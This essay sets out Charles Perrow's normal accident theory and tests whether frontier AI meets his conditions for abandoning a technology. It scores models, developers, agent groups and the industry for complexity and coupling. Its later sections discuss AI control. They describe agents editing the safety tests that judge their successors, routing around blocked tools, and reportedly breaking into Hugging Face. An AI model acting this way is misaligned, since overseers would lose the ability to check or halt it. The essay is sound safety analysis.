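# Perrow's case for abandoning unsafe technologies, and whether it applies to frontier AI

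## What Perrow argued and which technologies he would give up

Charles Perrow was an American sociologist at Yale who studied organizations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he set out a general theory of accidents, drawing on cases from nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships, dams, mines, spacecraft and genetic research. He attributed accidents much more to the properties of whole systems than to the mistakes of the people who own, design and run them. He concluded that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He thought society could live with most of these technologies but should give up two, nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

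Perrow's argument starts with the inevitability of accidents, but he would abandon a technology only if its worst accident would be intolerable and society would lose little by giving it up. Anyone can apply the same test to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training, testing and running them. The answer depends on exactly what the test requires, which Perrow worked out from a single accident at a reactor in Pennsylvania.

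### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had two loops of water. The primary loop, under high pressure, carried heat from the reactor core to a secondary loop, whose water turned to steam and drove the turbine. The accident began on March 28, 1979. According to Piccard's (2011) review of *Normal Accidents*, perhaps a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The leak probably set off a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the secondary loop. The turbine shut down, and the primary loop could no longer get rid of its heat.

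Emergency pumps came on as designed but pushed water against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have shown they were closed, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed. Meanwhile the core grew hotter. Control rods slid in automatically and stopped the chain reaction, but fission products keep decaying and giving off heat for days.

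As pressure in the primary loop rose, a relief valve opened to bring it down. The control system then sent the signal to close the valve, but it stayed open. A light on the panel indicated only that the signal had been sent and did not track the valve's position. The plant had added this light after an earlier failure of the same valve, a fix that Perrow calls parsimonious in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). Over the next 140 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of radioactive coolant, about a third of the core's capacity, escaped through the open valve.

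The stopped pumps, closed valves, stuck relief valve and misleading light all came into play within the first thirteen seconds. The operators were later blamed mainly for what they did next. High-pressure injection pumps had started to flood the core with cold water. The crew had no gauge for the water level in the core, but they did have readings for the pressurizer, a surge tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks in the pipes. The pressurizer was filling up. A full tank could mean broken pipes, and the operators were trained to prevent it, so they reduced the injection. But the core was losing water, and steam forming inside it had made the readings misleading. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), more than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone new to the control room had not seen the problem about two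 hours in. About ten hours after the first failure, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the containment building with about half the force that the building could withstand.

The President's Commission on the accident and Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, both named inappropriate action by the operators as the major cause. Perrow thought this was hindsight, because a decision of this kind becomes an error only when someone knows how the accident came out. The crew had contradictory readings, a computer printout that at one point ran an hour and a half late, and so many alarms sounding that they had to turn some off. They fitted what they saw to the accidents they had trained for, which were only those the designers had anticipated. One member of the commission conceded that a crew has to decide whether to cut the injection before it can know that cutting it is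 wrong.

Consultants from the Essex Corporation, reporting to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cleared the operators too. But they blamed the instruments, the emergency procedures and the training, all of which could be fixed. Perrow needed the stronger claim that fixing them would still leave plants open to unexpected failures. His best evidence is the history of the injection procedure. After the accident, Babcock and Wilcox told plants to keep the injection running. Several months later, a crew at another plant followed the new instruction and it proved dangerous, so the instruction went back to something close to the old one.

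A weakness in Perrow's case is that somebody had foreseen the interaction at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had met the same stuck valve and throttled the same pumps, but their reactor was running at nine percent of capacity and came to no harm. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment, but the memo was still held up inside the company when the accident happened. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had independently described nearly the whole sequence in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977. Perrow replies that utilities were filing about 2,000 event reports a year, that nobody could tell beforehand which ones mattered, and that most warnings are recognizable only afterwards.

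This is a convincing account of why organizations miss things. It is much weaker as proof that nobody could have prevented this particular accident, and Perrow later acknowledged that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard. He was alarmed because he thought an accident would eventually have happened even if they had tried hard.

### Accidents that belong to the system

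Perrow divides accidents into two kinds. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that the designers anticipated. In a system accident, which he also calls a "normal accident", several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not foresee and cannot understand in time. Both kinds begin with a small fault, so the size of the first fault doesn't distinguish them. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a piece of zirconium sheet tore loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. The builders had added the sheet late as a safety device and left it off the blueprints. Perrow counts this as a component failure accident.

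System accidents are the much rarer kind. Piccard reports Perrow's estimate that American nuclear plants have some 3,000 reported events a year, about a tenth of them serious enough to count as accidents. Five or ten percent of those are system accidents, or between fifteen and thirty a year across the industry. By "normal," Perrow means that the accident follows from what the system is, not that it happens often. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes in the 1999 edition of the book, as quoted in the reading notes *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022).

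Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity is how much its parts can affect each other in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so a disturbance in one spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow lists signs of each, including unfamiliar feedback loops for complexity and fixed sequences of steps for coupling.

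One of Perrow's examples, quoted at length in Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, shows how a coffee maker can be connected to an airliner's brakes in a way nobody designing a galley would think of. The airliner was over Iowa at night. A bundle of wires had chafed where it passed behind the coffee maker. One wire shorted to the coffee maker, which fed a far larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off the neighbouring wires. A circuit breaker that should have tripped did not, although it worked in later tests, and warning lights did not come on. The crew put out the fire, which reignited twice, and landed overweight without flaps, thrust reversal or antiskid. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

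A system can have one of the properties without the other. A university is complex, since students, departments and research projects affect each other in unplanned ways, but it is loosely coupled because another teacher can fill in and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it gives way, everyone understands what is happening, even if nobody can stop it. Both properties are matters of degree. Most interactions in any system are what Perrow calls linear, meaning that they happen in an expected order or at least in plain view. Piccard interprets this to mean that accident-prone systems may be 90 percent linear and safer ones 99 percent.

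Engineers usually respond to failure by adding a backup or an alarm. Perrow objects that each addition is one more part that can fail and interact with the rest. The Fermi reactor's zirconium sheet, for example, was a safety device. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), a paper by systems-safety researchers at MIT, accepts this point but then disagrees with him. It ranks redundancy among the least effective and most expensive routes to safety, and recommends others that often reduce complexity: replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, removing needless complexity, and loosening the coupling.

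Perrow would have accepted that such things work. He observes that jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once narrow routes and rules for separating aircraft were feasible. In 2001 he even wrote that engineers may in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. The disagreement is over whether a given technology can change in this way and still do what people want from it. He noted that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Every power reactor, whatever its design, also has to get rid of a great deal of heat for days after it shuts down.

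### Central orders and local judgement

Perrow argues that managers cannot reliably prevent the accidents that engineers cannot design away, because some systems need both central control and local discretion. In a tightly coupled system, a wrong move spreads before anyone can take it back, and only the top of the organization has a complete view of the system's state. Control therefore has to be central, with engineers working out procedures in advance and operators following them promptly without arguing. In a complex system, trouble comes from combinations of events that no procedure covers. The people closest to the equipment have the best chance of working out what is going on, so they need the freedom to set the manual aside. By this reasoning, a dam can run on central control and a university on local discretion, but a nuclear plant needs the same people to follow orders and use their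 own judgment at the same time.

Three Mile Island shows both sides of the dilemma. By following their training on the pressurizer, the operators deprived the core of water. But letting them improvise freely would also have been dangerous. The steam generators in the Babcock and Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in rival designs, and an operator with a wrong theory could have done a great deal of harm in that time.

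Perrow writes that he went over this problem endlessly. He could see why a plant needed both kinds of control but, in the 1999 edition, said he "could not find a way to have both." Two years later he more cautiously called the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible." The caution is appropriate because the dilemma rests on reasoning about what each property requires, with hardly any measurement. His own book reports a partial exception in chemical plants, where operators overrode the central automatic controls to isolate parts of the plant and shut them down by hand. He suspected that this compromise had serious drawbacks, but admitted that he did not know the industry well enough to say.

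Perrow wrote that quality control, training and experience reduce the number of accidents, but not to zero. He worried that one remedy, a highly centralized and authoritarian organization, might itself be harmful. His verdicts therefore depend on a limited claim, that no organization can fully satisfy both demands and so some system accidents will happen even in a well-run plant.

### Who gets hurt

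Perrow does not count all accidents equally. He sorts their victims into four classes. First-party victims are the operators and others who work on the site. Second-party victims use or serve the system without controlling it, such as a ship's passengers or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are innocent bystanders, such as people living under a flight path. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations harmed by radiation or toxic chemicals.

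Perrow gives most weight to bystanders and future generations. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s review of *Normal Accidents* (1985) quotes his reasons from page 67 of the book. From operators to future generations, the number of people rises steeply, while their compensation for bearing the risk and their knowledge of it shrink. A reactor operator earns a wage and has some idea of the danger, though Piccard questions how freely an unemployed person accepts such a job. Someone born on contaminated land fifty years later had no say in the matter and received none of the electricity.

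Perrow used this weighting to score technologies for catastrophic potential, his measure of how much harm their accidents could do. The review gives his rules from page 343. He left out operators, and he counted more than 100 deaths among passengers and other second-party victims as a catastrophe, though he said a threshold of 200 would give the same results. The technologies with the worst potential for bystanders and future generations were nuclear power, nuclear weapons and DNA research, where accidents "could be very, very large indeed." Chemical plants and ships with toxic or explosive cargoes ranked somewhat lower, because their accidents would normally kill hundreds rather than thousands or millions.

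The reviewer, otherwise an admirer, complained that this was a body count by another name. A more damaging complaint was that Perrow excluded ordinary pollution because it comes from normal operation rather than accidents, which the reviewer found strangely short-sighted in a writer so concerned about future generations. The exclusion also affects the comparison Perrow most needed to make, between nuclear power and coal. Smoke from a coal plant that works as designed adds nothing to its score for catastrophic potential, however many people it makes ill, so coal looks like a better substitute for nuclear power than it would if pollution were counted.

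### The policy chart

In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow plots the technologies he discusses on a chart. The horizontal axis is net catastrophic potential, which covers component failure accidents as well as system accidents. The vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, meaning what society loses by getting the same benefits another way or going without them. Curves divide the chart into three regions, and Perrow reaches a different verdict on the technologies in each.

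| Verdict | Place on the chart | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, low cost of alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives; the benefits may justify some risk, under tight limits | DNA research, some marine transport |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, or high cost of alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road traffic |

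The placements are rough, and Perrow called his own balancing of costs and benefits "impressionistic." He argued the case for low-cost alternatives most fully for nuclear power. In 1981 nuclear plants supplied about twelve percent of American electricity, and by his figures the non-nuclear plants kept for peak demand had more than twice that amount in idle capacity. He also expected more from energy conservation and solar power. Three years later he conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause "serious" economic disruption, and added only that this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area. The Columbia reviewer called his economics vague and superficial, with some justification. The cost of alternatives changes with time and place, so whether his verdict on nuclear power still holds is a separate question.

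For nuclear weapons the low score is harder to defend. A country that gives up its weapons while its rivals keep theirs takes on a security risk, which is different in kind from a higher electricity bill. Perrow acknowledged the risk when he listed unilateral nuclear disarmament among the bold social experiments that business and military leaders refuse to consider, calling it "a risky venture." He also insisted, on page 11 of the book, that no technological imperative obliges society to have power or weapons from the atom. That may be so, but it shows only that society can go without them, not what it would lose by doing so.

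In his 2001 article, Perrow offers two alternatives to abandoning a dangerous technology. It can be scaled back sharply, so that less can go wrong at once, or completely redesigned to be simpler and more loosely coupled. In the closing passage of the book, which the internet research group CAIDA reproduces in *normal accidents*, he likewise calls for abandoning some systems, redesigning others "regardless of short-run costs," and regulating the rest. He still thought some systems should be abandoned after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when he wrote that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are "just too dangerous to exist" (Perrow, 2011).

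### Why chemical plants stay

Perrow would not abandon every technology that combines interactive complexity with tight coupling, though readers often take him to mean this. An earlier chart in *Normal Accidents* sorts technologies by those two properties alone, and it puts chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the same quarter as nuclear plants. None of those three is on his list to abandon, and chemical plants get his mildest verdict. The chart places marine transport among the linear systems, yet he would restrict some of it more tightly than the chemical industry.

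Perrow would not abandon chemical plants, for several reasons. He considered them "not extremely high" on either complexity or coupling. Their safety record was bad, but the harm had been limited. The deadliest explosion he cites, at an I.G. Farben plant in Germany in 1921, killed 550 people. Modern economies also depend on what the plants make, so the cost of alternatives is high, though he believed that many toxic products served only private profit or the military.

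Perrow had scored the worst case for chemical plants as "hundreds, normally" of deaths, which proved far too low within the year. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the figures he later used. Perrow responded that hundreds of plants with the same potential had existed for decades and there had been one Bhopal. Such a catastrophe requires a gas release, wind blowing toward a sleeping town, and no warning, all on the same night. He cited an American government count of 17 releases in twenty years that could have matched Bhopal, had the other conditions been present. This explains why catastrophes are rare, but a plant is no safer because the wind happened to blow the right way during a release. By 2001 he was naming chemical plants among the systems whose operations society should shrink, move away from cities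 or in some cases shut down. A technology's place on the policy chart can therefore change as people learn how bad its accidents can be.

### The argument in steps

Perrow did not number his premises. Put in order, the case for abandoning a technology needs six of them.

1. In a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, failures will sooner or later combine in ways that nobody foresaw and nobody can stop in time.
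2. The technology in question is such a system, and no redesign would change that while keeping its benefits.
3. No organization can eliminate these accidents, because none can fully combine central control with freedom for operators to improvise.
4. The worst accident would be catastrophic, above all for bystanders and future generations.
5. Society could get the same benefits another way, or go without them, at a cost it can bear.
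6. Society should not run a risk of catastrophe that it can avoid at that cost, even if the accident is very unlikely in any one year.

If all six hold, society should give the technology up. Evidence about accidents, organizations and prices bears on the first five. The sixth is a moral judgement, and Perrow knew that many risk experts would reject it. They would compare nuclear power with coal by deaths per megawatt to date. He preferred to define the problem by its potential consequences, including those nobody has yet observed. On that view, a long run without a disaster offers little reassurance.

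The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If giving up the technology would mean losing far more than premise 5 allows, accidents remain just as inevitable and terrible, but the verdict changes to "restrict" or "tolerate," and the task becomes making the worst accident smaller. If premise 4 is false, the technology is one of the many that have system accidents but kill few people.

Premise 3 is more complicated. An organization that could reliably prevent system accidents would remove Perrow's special reason for despair, but it would still have to prevent ordinary accidents, which also count towards catastrophic potential. Perrow attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes, and did not regard them as true system accidents.

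## Scoring frontier AI for complexity and coupling

Premise 2 of Perrow's argument requires a technology to be both interactively complex and tightly coupled, with no redesign that would change this and keep its benefits. Whether frontier AI meets the premise depends first on what counts as "the system", because a single model will score differently from a thousand agents working on shared computers.

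Even a nuclear plant, which has a fence around it, can be defined as a system in more than one way. Perrow divided a plant into four levels: parts such as valves, units such as a steam generator, subsystems such as the secondary cooling loop, and the plant as a whole. He called damage confined to a part or unit an "incident" and used "accident" for damage to a subsystem or the whole plant. But Piccard's review also covers the entire fuel cycle, from the uranium mine to the storage of waste. Mining, taken alone, is one of Perrow's linear systems, so the wider boundary changes what is being scored.

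Frontier AI has at least four plausible boundaries:

- A single trained model, meaning the numerical weights that training produced and the computation that turns an input into an output.
- A developer's training and testing operation, with its staff, data, code, computing clusters and the tests its managers consult before a release.
- Many agents running at once. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer, and thousands of them may share the same machines.
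- The industry of competing developers, together with the chip makers and cloud companies that supply them.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that an "AI system" includes data pipelines, evaluation suites, review procedures, staff incentives and political pressures as well as the model. They point out that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, so tests of the model alone cannot establish that anything is safe. Treating a large model as one component hides the many parts and human decisions within it, which may make the system seem to have fewer interactions than it does. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, had already complained in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that evaluators tend to look only at the model and neglect the people and institutions around it.

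Widening the boundary raises complexity almost automatically, because each added part brings new possible interactions, but it tends to lower coupling, because separate organizations have slack between them. Perrow noticed this slack after the start of 2000, when many computers failed to handle the new date but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an airplane, and that these systems may be only loosely coupled to each other. A wide boundary can therefore hide a dangerous system inside a larger one that looks safe. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, recommend repeating the analysis for several boundaries, which is sensible as long as the results are kept separate.

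### Perrow's ten marks

Perrow gave six marks of a complex system. *Proximity* means parts with no connection in the production sequence sit close enough to damage each other, as the coffee maker and the wiring did on the airliner over Iowa. A *common-mode connection* is a part that serves several subsystems. When a heat exchanger that cools one subsystem and warms another fails, both malfunction, and operators see a mixture of symptoms from the two. *Unfamiliar feedback loops* carry the effects of a change back to its source by a path nobody planned. With *many interacting controls*, an operator who adjusts one setting alters what the others do. *Indirect information* means operators must infer the state of the system, as the crew at Three Mile Island had to infer the water level in the core. *Limited understanding* is most common in processes that transform materials instead of assembling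 them. Engineers may know from experience that a chemical reaction works without fully understanding why.

Perrow's four marks of tight coupling limit people's ability to recover when something goes wrong. The process is *time-dependent*, so people cannot pause it to think. Its steps must follow a *fixed sequence*, and there is only *one route to the goal*. There is also *little slack* in supplies, equipment or staff to absorb an error.

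In the tables, "high" means more complex or more tightly coupled. The scores for the developer's operation assume that people direct the research and use AI as a tool.

| Mark of complexity | Single model | Developer's operation | Many agents | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | High: unrelated skills share the same weights, so training one can disturb another | Medium: projects share clusters and code, but staff can separate them | High: agents work on the same machines, files and networks | Low: rival firms keep their models and data apart |
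| Common-mode connections | High: every output depends on the same weights | High: one faulty test can mislead every team that relies on it | High: copies of one model share its flaws | Medium: firms train different models but buy from the same few suppliers |
| Unfamiliar feedback loops | Medium: each word the model writes becomes input for the next | High: models grade other models and write some of their training data | High: agents respond to each other's output | Medium: one firm's release makes rivals hurry, though everyone knows about this loop |
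| Many interacting controls | Medium: users have few settings, but their instructions can conflict with the developer's | High: choices of data, rewards and filters alter each other's effects | High: each agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions | Medium: laws, investors and boards push in different directions |
| Indirect information | High: developers infer its reasons from outputs and partial probes | Medium: staff see hardware faults directly but judge safety from test scores | High: logs record more actions than anyone can read in time | High: firms keep unreleased models secret |
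| Limited understanding | High: nobody can fully predict its behaviour from its weights | Medium: staff understand the machines but not everything that training will produce | High: no established theory predicts what a large group will do | Medium: competition is familiar, but the effects of the product are not |

Groups of agents score high on every mark, and the single model scores high on four of the six. "Proximity" is the hardest to apply to software. Perrow was thinking of explosions and chafed wires, and someone who limits the word to physical distance would score the model low. "Limited understanding" is easy to apply, because training a model is much more like a chemical reaction than an assembly line. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the sudden and unpredictable growth of AI capabilities as one reason accidents are hard to avoid.

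Experience doesn't solve this problem as quickly as it might. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, operators had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 came from reactors as large as the one that melted. Developers of frontier models always have little experience with comparable systems, since a frontier model is by definition among the most capable anyone has built.

| Mark of coupling | Single model | Developer's operation | Many agents | Industry |
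|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependence | Low: a user can hold an answer for as long as checking takes | Low: staff can pause a training run and resume from a saved copy | High: agents can take many steps before a person reads the first | Medium: delay costs a firm sales and position but breaks nothing |
| Fixed sequence | High: the computation runs through its layers in one order | Medium: early training must come first, but staff can repeat or reorder later steps | Low: agents choose the order of their own steps | Low: each firm sets its own schedule |
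| One route to the goal | Low: the model can solve most problems in several ways | Low: different methods can produce similar models | Low: an agent that meets an obstacle can try another tool | Low: many firms pursue the same goal by different means |
| Little slack | Medium: errors pass through the layers unchecked, but users can discard the result | Medium: saved copies help, but computing time is scarce and deadlines press | Medium: limits on access absorb errors, but only if someone has set them in advance | Medium: firms could wait, but rivalry discourages it |

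Perrow's marks of tight coupling differ in importance, but he attached no weights to them, so simply counting them is a poor guide. By that count, none of the four is tightly coupled, because none scores high on more than one mark. The fixed order of a model's layers endangers nobody as long as a person reads the output before acting on it. Time-dependence matters far more, because it determines whether anyone can intervene.

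The two low scores for agents are also less reassuring than they look. In a university, alternative routes help people recover from a mistake because those same people choose the route. When agents are running, the route is chosen by the agents, which are what operators are trying to control. An agent that tries another tool when one is blocked is loosely coupled by Perrow's list, but this also makes it harder to stop. Groups of agents are therefore tightly coupled wherever they can change live systems without waiting for anyone. Isolation loosens the coupling if it holds, but it did not hold when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The single model, the developer's operation and the industry are loosely coupled by these scores.

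### How others have scored AI

Researchers were applying Perrow's theory to AI well before agents of this kind existed. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He described neural networks as opaque, since nobody can formally prove how they will behave and tests in simulation cannot cover everything they will meet in use. Operators may not know what a near-accident would look like, so they lose the chance to learn from one. He added that AI systems in financial markets, in computer networks and on battlefields act so fast that people have trouble halting an error even after they have found it. He also argued that developers with a deadline have reason to overlook small anomalies, that firms hesitate to share incident details with rivals, and that a race rewards whoever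 deploys first.

Opacity is relevant to complexity and speed to coupling, but competitive pressure is not one of Perrow's marks of either. Perrow held in 2001 that the purest system accident happens with no production pressure, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Pressure matters because it causes more of the small failures that may then combine. Competitive pressure therefore gave Maas a good reason to expect more accidents, but not another reason to call the system complex or tightly coupled.

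Maas also allowed for two exceptions. An algorithm that advises a court on sentencing may be biased, but the court takes time to act on the advice, so someone could catch the error first. In medicine and transport, everyone involved has some interest in safety and in sharing what they learn. He thought neither exception held in competitive settings such as war. His diagnosis therefore applies most strongly to fast, networked applications, and much less to a laboratory that trains a model over several months.

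Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's theory into a scoring procedure. An analyst picks a "target" that the AI can affect, scores its coupling and complexity, and looks up the combination in a grid. Linear and loosely coupled systems get a low risk of a system accident, complex and loosely coupled ones a medium risk, and complex and tightly coupled ones a risk labelled "catastrophic". Analysts who disagree about whether a complex AI system is loosely or tightly coupled would therefore rate it two steps apart. The choice of target also matters. For an AI controller in a chemical plant, the target could be an electrical signal, a valve, the flow through the valve or the reaction downstream, each with different consequences.

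Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI at two points on Perrow's chart. They put then-current AI among complex but loosely coupled systems and future AI near nuclear plants. Their example of growing complexity is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate stages, and engineers could check the result of each stage before the next began. A single neural network now does the whole job, with no checkpoints in between. They scored coupling low because few systems at the time connected one model to another, but they expected this to change. That reason no longer holds, because AI agents now form such connected systems when they call other programs, read their results and pass work to further agents.

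Work from 2025 and 2026 supports a high score for complexity more strongly than a high score for coupling. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on systems of many agents, explains why the two can differ. When designers let each agent act on local information, the group can grow and can survive the failure of a member, but even simple local rules can produce group behaviour that is hard to predict, verify or control. The uses it lists, such as power grids, traffic signals and automated trading, also leave little time for a decision. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes unintended behaviour that stays inside a group of agents, and mostly makes the group fail or work badly, from unintended behaviour that affects the outside world. Only the second kind could produce the victims Perrow cared most about. Both papers concern groups of agents in general, and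 neither reports measurements from inside a frontier developer.

Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to study whole systems, as Perrow did, but they doubt that the famous disasters came from unforeseeable interactions. They think people mostly knew about the hazards and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. If they are right, a high score for complexity explains less than Perrow thought, and an organization that listened to its staff could prevent more disasters.

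### The case for a lower score

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can restore an earlier one if a new version misbehaves. A large training run takes months, which gives staff time to investigate anything odd. Perrow's chart places research and development firms near the complex, loosely coupled corner, close to universities. A researcher at such a firm can repeat an experiment, change the order of the work or drop a project, and the firm can keep operating.

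There is also slack between the development of AI and its adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the invention of AI methods, the building of applications and their adoption each happen at a different pace. It predicts that the transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. A hospital or bank that takes years to adopt a new model can use that time to discover its faults.

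However, a technology that is adopted slowly can still fail quickly. Electricity took decades to spread, yet Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled because a fault spreads immediately once the grid is built. We can use the pace of AI adoption to estimate how soon a tightly coupled system might exist, but not how quickly an error would move through it.

Rollback has limits as well. Restoring last week's model does not recall the emails that this week's model sent or the data it copied. Someone also has to notice the problem first, which takes longer when the model is opaque. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw them. Bianchi and colleagues add "availability" to Perrow's framework because, unlike reactors, many AI models are available to anyone with ordinary hardware, so the points of failure are scattered across the world. Rollback does work well for a model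 that stays on the developer's own computers and only answers questions, so a low coupling score is fair in that case.

### When agents do the research

The research firm in Perrow's analysis is loosely coupled largely because its work passes from person to person. One person has an idea, a colleague reads the code, a manager decides whether to use the computing time, and any of them can take a day to think. If AI agents take over those jobs, the steps may stay the same, but most of the waiting disappears.

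*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines a case of this sort, in which a frontier developer uses an AI coding agent on its internal work. It defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes to code, infrastructure, tests and deployment in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is very close to Perrow's tight coupling, but usefully adds a time limit.

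A simple test for tight coupling compares two times. Let S be the time between a bad change and harm that is hard to undo. Let R be the time people need to notice the change, work out what it did, and stop or reverse it. The system is tightly coupled with respect to that change if R is greater than S. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that determine whether a person can step in: the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how often anyone looks, and how easily they can correct a fault. The delay largely determines S, and the other three determine R.

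Suppose an agent changes a safety test that every training job uses, and the jobs pick up the new version within ten minutes. If a person reviews such changes once a day, R can be 24 hours or more while S is perhaps an hour, so the coupling is tight. If the developer instead holds every change for two days before it takes effect, S rises above 48 hours and a daily reviewer has time to catch the problem, even though the agent is just as opaque.

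In the earlier table, automated research raises the developer's coupling score from low to high for time-dependence and, unless someone has built in a delay, from medium to high for lack of slack. The feedback loops also get worse, since an agent may be editing the tests staff will use to judge its successor. These changes move the developer out of the corner of the chart where Perrow put research firms and much nearer to nuclear plants.

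Premise 2 also depends on whether a redesign could loosen the coupling and keep the benefits. Delays and human review loosen it, but they also slow down research that developers automate for speed. A developer that held back only changes to tests, permissions and released models for review would lose far less time than one that held back every change. The premise is therefore plausible for a developer that lets agents change those things unchecked, but nobody has established it for automated research in general.

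A rule requiring review also guarantees little by itself. Maas cites the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. People were nominally in charge of the decision, but operators who trust a machine can approve even its mistaken requests out of habit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) gives a similar account of Three Mile Island, where staff had handled years of minor anomalies with improvised workarounds. These became standard practice, until the way staff worked differed greatly from the written procedures. Anyone scoring a developer's coupling should therefore time its reviewers at work on a busy day and give the written rules little weight.

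### Mistakes that change the score

An analyst can easily change the boundary of the system midway without noticing. A critic may take opacity from the single model, speed from a group of agents and worldwide reach from the industry, and then add them up. Each observation is true of something, but the critic has not shown that any one system has all three properties. Defenders of AI can make the same mistake in the other direction, for instance by pointing out that customers can switch to another supplier. Switching gives the industry slack, but it doesn't help a developer whose agents are damaging its own code.

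Bianchi and colleagues call current AI loosely coupled because few systems connect models. Yet they describe a voice assistant that children used to order toys as tightly coupled to its speech recognition and its owner's credit card. Both statements can be true, because the first is about models and the second is about a household product. The confusion arises because their chart plots "current AI" as a single dot, which can't represent both.

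Another mistake is to treat opacity as coupling. According to a note on *Normal Accidents* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, many health care organizations are complex by Perrow's definition, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. An inscrutable model that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor who will decide next week is complex but loosely coupled, while a twenty-line trading program can be tightly coupled even if its owner understands every line. Perrow's dam is simple and tightly coupled, which makes it a counterexample to the claim in Dulac, Marais and Leveson's *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that tight coupling leads to complexity.

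Opacity affects coupling in one indirect way: people take longer to understand what an opaque system has done, which increases R. This effect belongs in the estimate of R, and adding a separate point for coupling because the model is a black box would count it twice.

### A theory without an agreed measure

A more basic objection to any of these scores is that Perrow never said how to measure complexity or coupling. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins argued that the concepts are so ill-defined that there is serious doubt about what the theory covers, and that it applies to very few accidents in any case.

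Even the number of marks varies between lists, and the choice of list can change a result. The list of six marks of complexity and four of coupling comes from Perrow's book as Piccard summarizes it. Perrow's own 2001 table has eight of complexity and six of coupling, and *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) has thirteen altogether. One of the extra marks of tight coupling in the 2001 table is that buffers exist only where designers deliberately put them, whereas a loosely coupled system also has some by luck. Groups of agents would score high on this mark because their limits on access are deliberate buffers, so their coupling would look tighter than it does on the shorter list.

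Specialists who share the definitions still disagree about familiar cases. Researchers who study unusually reliable organizations have cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that neither is complex or tightly coupled, because controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Perrow had put the airways near the middle of his chart. Since experts still disagree about where air traffic control belongs on the chart after decades of observation, any confident placement of AI deserves some suspicion.

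Williams and Yampolskiy call the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective" and warn that fine distinctions in coupling are likely to be arbitrary. In their case study, a robot vacuum cleaner whose movements could do perhaps $200 of damage gets a medium risk of a system accident. A complex, loosely coupled research laboratory would get the same rating on the grid. The grid is useful for comparing two designs of one system, but it cannot rank systems as different as these.

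Complexity can be measured in narrow settings. Sammarco reports a study in which Wolf built an index of oil refineries' complexity from the number of processing units, the pipes between them and the points where pipes meet. Refineries that were complex and tightly coupled had more fires, explosions and releases of hazardous material. This supports Perrow, but the index works only for refineries.

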